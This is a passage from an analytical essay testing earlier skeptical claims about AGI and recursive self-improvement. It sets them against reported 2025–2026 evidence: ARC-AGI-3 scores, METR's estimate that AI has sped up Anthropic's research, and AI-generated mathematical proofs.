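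The dates also show that the designers did not create ARC-AGI-3 because systems had beaten ARC-AGI-2. They previewed the third test in the summer of 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest scored only 24% on the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published in January, already describes the new games in some detail. ARC-AGI-2 looks more like a response to defeat, since it came out three months after o3's result.

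The definition has barely changed. In 2019 intelligence meant efficiency in acquiring skills, and in 2026 AGI means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. But the test now measures efficiency differently. The 2019 formula counts everything a system knew beforehand against it, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a model makes in the game and ignores its training and any thinking between moves. Astra may be highly efficient by the test but very inefficient by the formula, though nobody knows how to measure efficiency by the formula.

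*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a different criticism, that an approach tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for such puzzles rather than general intelligence. Similarly, when a student trains for years on IQ tests, a high score no longer predicts much about the student's other abilities.

The designers admit in their paper that the gap between AI and human ability is "definitionally a moving target", and they say that each version is meant to measure whatever gap is left. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it weakens any argument for skepticism that rests on a low score. Because the designers choose tasks that AI fails, AI will fail each new version soon after its release. How long each version lasts is more informative. The first lasted five years and the second 16 months, and Astra got more than halfway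 on the third in under six months.

Before anyone knew how AI systems would progress on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of his test, Chollet told *Fast Company* that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six months, which is rapid. By his own test, LLM-based systems have made real progress towards AGI, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 complaint that they had set back progress towards it.

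### Etzioni's survey, ten years on

Etzioni first looked for evidence in a 2016 survey of AAAI fellows. Most of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. None expected it within ten years, and they were right. Six chose 10 to 25 years, and their forecast is now being tested because that period began in March 2026.

The survey's main weakness was that respondents could choose only one answer and couldn't give a probability. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years would tick "more than 25 years", and so would someone who put the chance at 1%, even though the first person has much more reason to worry. Bostrom's surveys had asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

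Allan Dafoe and Russell also objected in their reply that Etzioni had presented his survey as a correction to Bostrom's when the results agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents, too, had thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50%. Unlike Etzioni, Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would have a bad or catastrophic effect. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could have used his own figures to run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also compared his reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst of it is decades away.

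Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended the use of data, and said "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements.

### Four canaries

The 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* offered a better test, because it named specific abilities. Etzioni called them canaries in the coal mine, meaning that if AI achieved one, a breakthrough was on the way. He excluded games such as Go because he thought the engineers deserved the credit for those. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for human in conversation, because human-level AI would already be here by the time a machine passed it.

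Etzioni's first canary was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants independence, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking is going badly, and practises it. Etzioni said that no machine even remotely did this. Today's models do some of it. They can generate practice problems, check their answers and supply the results for further training, as in the suspected ARC training. In ARC-AGI-3, they also have to work out the goal for themselves. But people still choose what the models should get better at, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

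Etzioni's second warning sign was self-driving cars, and he said only human-level driving would count. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen, so this sign has partly appeared.

Etzioni's third canary was an AI doctor, which would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues as well as read scans. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Google's AMIE system interviewed, by text chat, actors playing patients, and specialists rated its consultations above those of primary-care doctors on most measures. The study covered the interview and the diagnosis, much of what Etzioni asked for. But AMIE couldn't examine anyone, and the actors had only the complications in their scripts. No AI system yet does a doctor's whole job across the range of cases a doctor sees, so this canary has also only partly appeared.

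The fourth of Etzioni's warning signs has appeared. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. He wrote that it would be a warning sign if Alexa could hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. ChatGPT could do this when it came out in November 2022, less than three years after he wrote, and later models do it much better. They also handle the trophy question easily. Etzioni hadn't noticed that programs were already getting better at such questions. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had raised the best score on a standard set of similar sentences from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people.

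Etzioni made the broader claim that signs like these will come before human-level AI. He also promised "ample time" between the first dead canary and human-level AI, enough to design off-switches and agree on limits. Neither claim can be tested yet, because human-level AI hasn't arrived. The order of events so far fits the first, but the second is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. If the canaries are inflection points that signal a breakthrough, their deaths are a reason to think time is short.

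Etzioni quoted Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars and said Ng would be entirely correct until the "canaries," Etzioni's warning signs, started dying. One of the four signs has now appeared in full and the other three in part, so by Etzioni's own rule Ng's remark is no longer a reason not to worry.

Etzioni doesn't seem to have applied the rule. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), he was still discussing what the real signs of AGI would be. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, he told *The New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for talk about existential risk. He may have had good reasons, for example if conversation had turned out to be a poor sign of general ability, as chess did. But that would mean his list was wrong, and he hasn't published a new one.

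Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, has attached deadlines and money to his tests, which makes them harder to evade. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. Marcus would lose if AI could do three of five tasks: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on ten harder tasks, including writing books of Pulitzer quality and making discoveries of Nobel quality. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Neither deadline has passed, so Marcus's forecasts can't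 be tested yet. But Brundage accepted odds of ten to one against himself, which makes sense only if he thought AI was very likely to succeed.

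## The claim that machines cannot speed up their own improvement

An intelligence explosion needs a loop in which each round of self-improvement makes the next one faster. Maciej Cegłowski, François Chollet and Toby Walsh all thought this loop would fail, but at different points. Cegłowski and Walsh said that the learning systems of 2016 didn't improve their own design. Chollet said that no AI would ever build one greater than itself. Walsh and Chollet also said that self-improvement wouldn't lead to an explosion even if it happened. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, AI could be speeding up AI research now and still never set off an explosion.

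### Cegłowski's argument that there is nothing to tweak

Cegłowski based his argument on the AI that was succeeding in 2016, which engineers built by training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data. A trained network is a mass of numbers that nobody can read. In his talk on Idle Words, he concluded that there was no place to make repeated improvements to it "short of retraining on even more data". He compared self-improvement to brain surgery. He couldn't find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he was the best neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected. Artificial networks seemed to be the same.

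He was right that nobody improves a network by adjusting its numbers by hand. AI researchers instead change the code that trains the next network, the problems it is trained on, or how long it reasons before answering, and then train again. An AI that writes code and runs experiments can do the same. Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better machine, whether or not it can modify itself.

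The transformer and the reasoning models also showed that more data is only one way to improve AI. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described a small but complete self-improvement loop. AlphaEvolve, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, rewrote a heavily used piece of Gemini's own training code, which Google says cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing algorithms had seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it.

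In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the term "self-improvement" and asks what exactly the "self" is. The question is fair, because in practice one model helps a large staff build a different model. But this distinction hardly matters if each model makes the next one arrive sooner.

### Walsh on doing a task and getting better at it

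Walsh considered his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest against a singularity. He thought its proponents confused being good at a task with being able to improve at it. By 2016, deep learning had become very good at recognising speech and objects. Walsh pointed out that none of this had improved deep learning itself, and that people had made every improvement to the algorithms through hard work. He added that people have the same limitation, since they find it much easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

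The distinction doesn't hold when the task is AI research. Designing a network and testing a training method are tasks that a machine can learn, like any others. Researchers showed this on a small scale within months. In June 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues published *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, in which one neural network learned to serve as the training rule for another. That November, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained a network to design other networks. Neither project led to runaway growth, because each automated one step of a process that people had set up. An LLM agent can attempt many of the steps in such a process.

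Walsh's argument from diminishing returns has held up better. AI research often makes quick gains and then stalls. Walsh also cited Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists understand about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. So even if AI systems improve exponentially, the problems they must solve to improve further may get harder even faster.

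His other four arguments are weaker:

- A dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. This is true, but extra speed does help a system that can already play. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that a machine might also have better mental representations than ours, which would improve the quality of its thinking and not only the speed.
- Human intelligence is no special tipping point. In a later restatement on Scroll.in, the argument is that the tipping point can hardly be below human level, or people could already have started the loop, and that it may be too far above us to reach. But the point that matters is when machines do more of the useful AI research than people do, and it can arrive without human intelligence being special.
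- Intelligence may have limits. Walsh himself saw no reason to think that humans are close to them.
- Some problems are too hard for any computer. Nobody has shown that building a better AI is one of them.

Roman Yampolskiy had published similar arguments a year before Walsh. He matched his own arguments to each of Walsh's six but still leaned towards expecting a singularity, so we can conclude little from Walsh's list without some estimate of how fast returns diminish.

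Walsh ended his paper by suggesting that people might reach superhuman AI without a singularity: "We might just have to program much of this painfully ourselves." Ten years later, Anthropic says that its model Claude writes most of its code. Walsh still thinks superintelligence is probably some way off, according to Slovenske novice's *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco*, which summarises his 2026 article for *The Guardian*. He reasons that being very good at specific tasks isn't the same as being more intelligent than people at everything. The same article describes ways in which a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. This is consistent with his 2016 forecast of 30 or 40 years, which already implied superhuman AI between 2046 and 2056.

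### Chollet's argument that no brain has designed a greater one

Chollet observed that no single person can build an AI greater than a human mind. He argued that if anyone does, it will be civilisation as a whole, through billions of people and tools accumulated over centuries. He concluded that a superhuman AI would be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. He also wrote, "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process."

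In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky tries to state the premise missing from Chollet's argument. It would have to be something like the claim that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Deep Blue had already refuted that for chess, and AlphaGo Zero for Go. If designing AI is an exception, Chollet needs to explain why. Yudkowsky also thought that the word "individual" made no difference to the argument, because one agent that does as much as a hundred agents acting together has the same effect on the world.

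To test the claim about brains, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds run 1,000 times faster. They have computers but can't do new physics or biology experiments. If brains were never a bottleneck, AI would arrive no sooner. He guessed progress might go 50 times faster, but thought computers 1,000 times faster would make current research go at most five times faster.

Chollet's observation about people is correct, but it's weak evidence about machines. Nobody can copy a great researcher ten thousand times or give her a larger brain, but a company can do something close to both with a model.

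### Science as a loop that already exists

Chollet had a better argument, which doesn't depend on what one mind can do. Self-improving systems are everywhere, he wrote. Good robots build better robots, empires use their conquests to conquer more, and investors reinvest their profits. None of them explodes, because improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. Science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and Chollet thought it advances at a constant rate. Physics, for example, made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before.

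Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracy and the need for every newborn to learn everything from scratch. Chollet had also claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, but world GDP has done roughly that for a long time. Boaz Barak disagreed with Chollet about science and thought it was accelerating, because scientists use its results, such as computer simulation, to get more results. This part of the dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a unit of scientific progress.

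Another weakness of the comparison is that a better AI model can produce more AI researchers, in the form of copies of itself, while a better theory of physics doesn't produce more physicists. The number of human scientists grew because populations and universities grew, and only to a small extent because science advanced. Steady progress from an ever larger workforce is good evidence that discoveries get harder, but much weaker evidence about what happens when discoveries enlarge the workforce.

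Chollet later put his position more clearly on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said recursive self-improvement is real, but bottlenecks typically keep it from leading to an explosion.

### When a loop speeds up

Economists have a simple model of this dispute. Let $A$ be the level of AI software and $R$ the amount of research effort. Software then grows at the rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

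where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder each improvement becomes as the software gets better.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that $R$ rises in proportion to $A$. The growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, better software grows faster, and if it is smaller, better software grows more slowly. Each time $A$ doubles, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of $2^{\beta-\lambda}$. This is how it works out when $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

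| $\lambda$ | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 of the previous time | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the previous time | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better on whatever scale $A$ uses. Even in the bottom row, where the critics are right and growth keeps slowing, this takes about 20 years. Walsh's example of a machine that improves forever without reaching twice its starting level requires returns that shrink much faster than those in the bottom row.

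The top row has the opposite problem. Its doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point. A 1960 paper fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

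The philosopher David Thorstad uses the population example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the most thorough recent critique of the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that their intelligence would then grow until it is several orders of magnitude greater than that of people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says a claim like this needs very strong evidence.

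Thorstad thinks the evidence shows that ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once the easy ones are caught. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, but only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. Its research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that replacing people with machines won't help, because the easy ideas run out however capable the researcher is.

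All of this shows that $\beta$ is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than $\lambda$. The chip figures suggest it is smaller. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. Effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, and the growth rate stayed the same. In the model, a steady growth rate requires $4.2\lambda = 21.5\beta$, so $\lambda/\beta$ is about 5. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but chips improved so much faster that progress would still have sped up if chips had been able to do their own research.

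In farming, by contrast, research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. If yields rose by half over that time and $\lambda$ is 1, the ratio is about 0.6, and a loop with that ratio would slow down.

For AI software, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio, centred on about 1.2. This range allows both runaway improvement and a steady slowdown. The ratio would also fall as software approached its limits, so a loop could speed up at first and slow down later.

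Thorstad also criticises the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people at least as intelligent as Turing designed nothing comparable.

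He wrote that exponentially more computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR provided an answer to the second challenge the following year, when it published its time horizons.

Thorstad's case is strong against the most extreme forecasts but much weaker against the claim that AI will soon be far better than it is now. He concedes that diminishing returns may not stop research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond today's knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to Thorstad and other philosophers, takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

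### Computers and calendar time

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas in experiments, and software can't manufacture chips. If automated researchers become a thousand times more numerous while the supply of chips stays the same, most of them will spend their time waiting for results. Thorstad gives the general rule that if one-tenth of a process can't go faster, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast.

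Yudkowsky's guesses from 2017 show how much this matters. If 1,000 times more thinking makes progress 50 times faster, then progress rises as thinking to the power of 0.57, because $1000^{0.57} \approx 50$. With $\beta$ at 1, that loop slows down. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which is like having more computers. He guessed that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold, which adds 0.23 to the exponent. The total is 0.8, the bottom row of the table. These offhand figures prove nothing about AI, but they show that someone can expect faster researchers to help enormously without expecting an explosion from software alone, which would require $\beta$ to be below 0.8.

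Each round of self-improvement also takes time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. The paper shows that growth can't head towards infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, and each model is at most twice as able as the last, ability can double at most once a month. That would still be frighteningly fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its generations currently last at least a month or two.

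### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about themselves

Most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from the two companies with the most to gain or lose from the answer.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the code Anthropic merges into its products and systems | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day | In the second quarter of 2026, 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Anthropic |
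| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Automated "research intern" | Achieved by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Speedup of Anthropic's progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Agents' answers to two unpublished research questions | The original researchers rejected both | Kirgis and colleagues |

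The code figures are the easiest to misread, because writing code is only part of research and a machine may write more lines than it needs. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figures imply for research. If code and everything else contribute equally, so that output rises with the square root of the amount of code, then eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. In every model that Kwa (2026) considered, the gain for each researcher was more than twofold. But he assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

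The "leads" figure sounds more dramatic than it is, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI's "intern" has the same limitation. OpenAI defines it as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

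Outsiders have found the same pattern. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged neither result good enough. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that Walsh's gap has moved. Machines can now do much of the work of improving AI, but they aren't yet good at deciding which improvements to try.

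### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows whether progress itself has sped up. In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi puts the estimate at that time at 1.5 times or more and says the system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, raised it to about 1.7.

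METR then published an estimate based on its staff's work inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 people, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They estimated a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune theirs more closely to the tests.

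METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. The guess is uncertain, and METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further caveats from the assessment: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

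Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even a real twelvefold gain for each person wouldn't make the company twelve times as fast, because everyone still has to wait for experiments to finish.

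The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

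These are good reasons for caution, but while fast progress may please investors, it also makes Anthropic look less safe. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97. METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, it found that the company's argument didn't adequately support its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research (METR, 2026).

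A company can improve twice as fast without being on the way to an explosion. If Anthropic has in effect added a large number of machine researchers, then in the model its pace rises whether $\lambda$ is above or below $\beta$, and the two cases differ only in what happens afterwards. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit, and it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

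### Absent, impossible or not explosive

Walsh was broadly right in February 2016 that deep learning didn't improve deep learning, but this is no longer true. Cegłowski's claim that there was nothing to tweak except the data is also out of date. The strongest reading of both claims, that no AI improves AI without people, still holds. In July 2026, Sam Altman said we are now "in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that AI can't yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. METR's interviews at Anthropic support this, since staff said that AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though they also saw signs that this would soon change.

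Chollet's claim that an AI could never build a greater one cannot yet be tested, either as worded or on its strongest reading, because no AI has been given the whole job of building another. Few specialists seem to share his confidence. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey in which all but two of 25 experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, though they committed to very little by saying only that it could. Events have overtaken Chollet's supporting claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If METR is even roughly right, Anthropic sped up mainly by adding machine thinking to human thinking, without faster growth in training compute.

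Walsh's and Chollet's claim that self-improvement won't be explosive cannot yet be tested. It would be refuted if the pace of progress kept doubling at shorter and shorter intervals without a matching increase in chips and spending. So far the pace has doubled about once, at one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's models are far better in 2029 but its pace is still only about twice the old rate, Walsh's diminishing returns will be the most likely explanation. Chollet also made the more specific forecast that progress would be linear. There is still no agreed scale for measuring this, but on Anthropic's index, progress that earlier looked linear has since accelerated.

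## Kelly's claim that thinking alone does not produce discoveries

Kevin Kelly's fifth heresy is that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He calls the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. People who expect an intelligence explosion often expect many discoveries to follow quickly, with cures for cancer and old age arriving soon after the first superhuman machine.

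Kelly coined the word "thinkism" in an older essay, *Thinkism*. In it, he supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". The believers he quotes describe an AI that takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to several laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced technology.

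Nobody knows how a cell ages, and Kelly argues that even the cleverest reader couldn't work it out from the existing scientific literature. That takes experiments, which give contradictory results and lead to more experiments. These take days, months or years, because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Some also need huge machines. Kelly writes that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

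Kelly argues that simulations do not avoid the wait, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Researchers have to check the simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace, to find out whether the missing part matters. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

He is right about complete simulations, but people rarely need them. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute using only a few measurements of the air at each point on a grid. But it learned from 39 years of weather records, which supports Kelly's other point that somebody has to collect the data first.

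Kelly concedes that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths, and that AI will "significantly" accelerate discovery, partly by asking questions no human would ask. But he denies that progress will be instant.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Kelly took his examples from biology and physics. Mathematicians don't have to wait for physical experiments, so if thinking alone can ever produce discoveries, it should do so in mathematics.

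FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes its top tier as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The record rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro, 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and also solved the last problem that no AI had previously solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

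The first and last scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 faulty problems and dropped seven. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original problems, but this doesn't seem to have helped its models much. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it hadn't.

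Every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem already had an answer, so solving one isn't a discovery. To test for discoveries, Epoch turned to the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which are hard and others merely neglected. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the online list of Erdős problems, hadn't known about those papers.

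Bloom then chose 68 open problems that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two of the 68, and the others solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

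The low score partly reflects the Lean requirement. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, the written proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Thinking was enough to produce some discoveries in mathematics, and more thinking produced a few more, but Astra could not solve most important open problems at this price.

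### 722 manuscripts and who has checked them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. If each family represents one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of those it attempted.

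One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to compute. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The new proof had passed a check in Lean, but he thought almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs in the release.

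Most of the results have been checked less than that. By late November about 42% of the main ones had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which ruined an argument in one paper and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

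A successful Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from the rules of logic, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. This has already caused trouble with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof, published in September, concludes that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, has said only that it has "apparently" been solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model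 AI*.

OpenAI also claimed in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics. Existence here means that the theory rests on consistent mathematical foundations. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November, though they said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, disputes the proof's importance in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. He points out that the official prize statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless the theory is also shown to have further properties, which OpenAI hasn't done. His later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, reports that the written proof is now public but that the committee's assessments of OpenAI's related physics claims are very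 incomplete.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of what OpenAI announced, but that part is enough to show that a machine can make mathematical discoveries by thinking. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the proof extends work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, only a shortage of thinkers held this result back, which is what Kelly calls thinkism. Witten guesses that the second half of the problem is "pretty far off", because there is no similar earlier work to build on.

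The release also bears out one of Kelly's concessions. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. They suspect the model generated these questions itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point.

### Proteins, drugs and beginners at the bench

The AI in *Thinkism* was supposed to solve protein folding in hours. AlphaFold now predicts the shape of most proteins in minutes, whereas finding a single shape in the laboratory could take years. This has spared biologists many experiments, but DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment over almost half a century.

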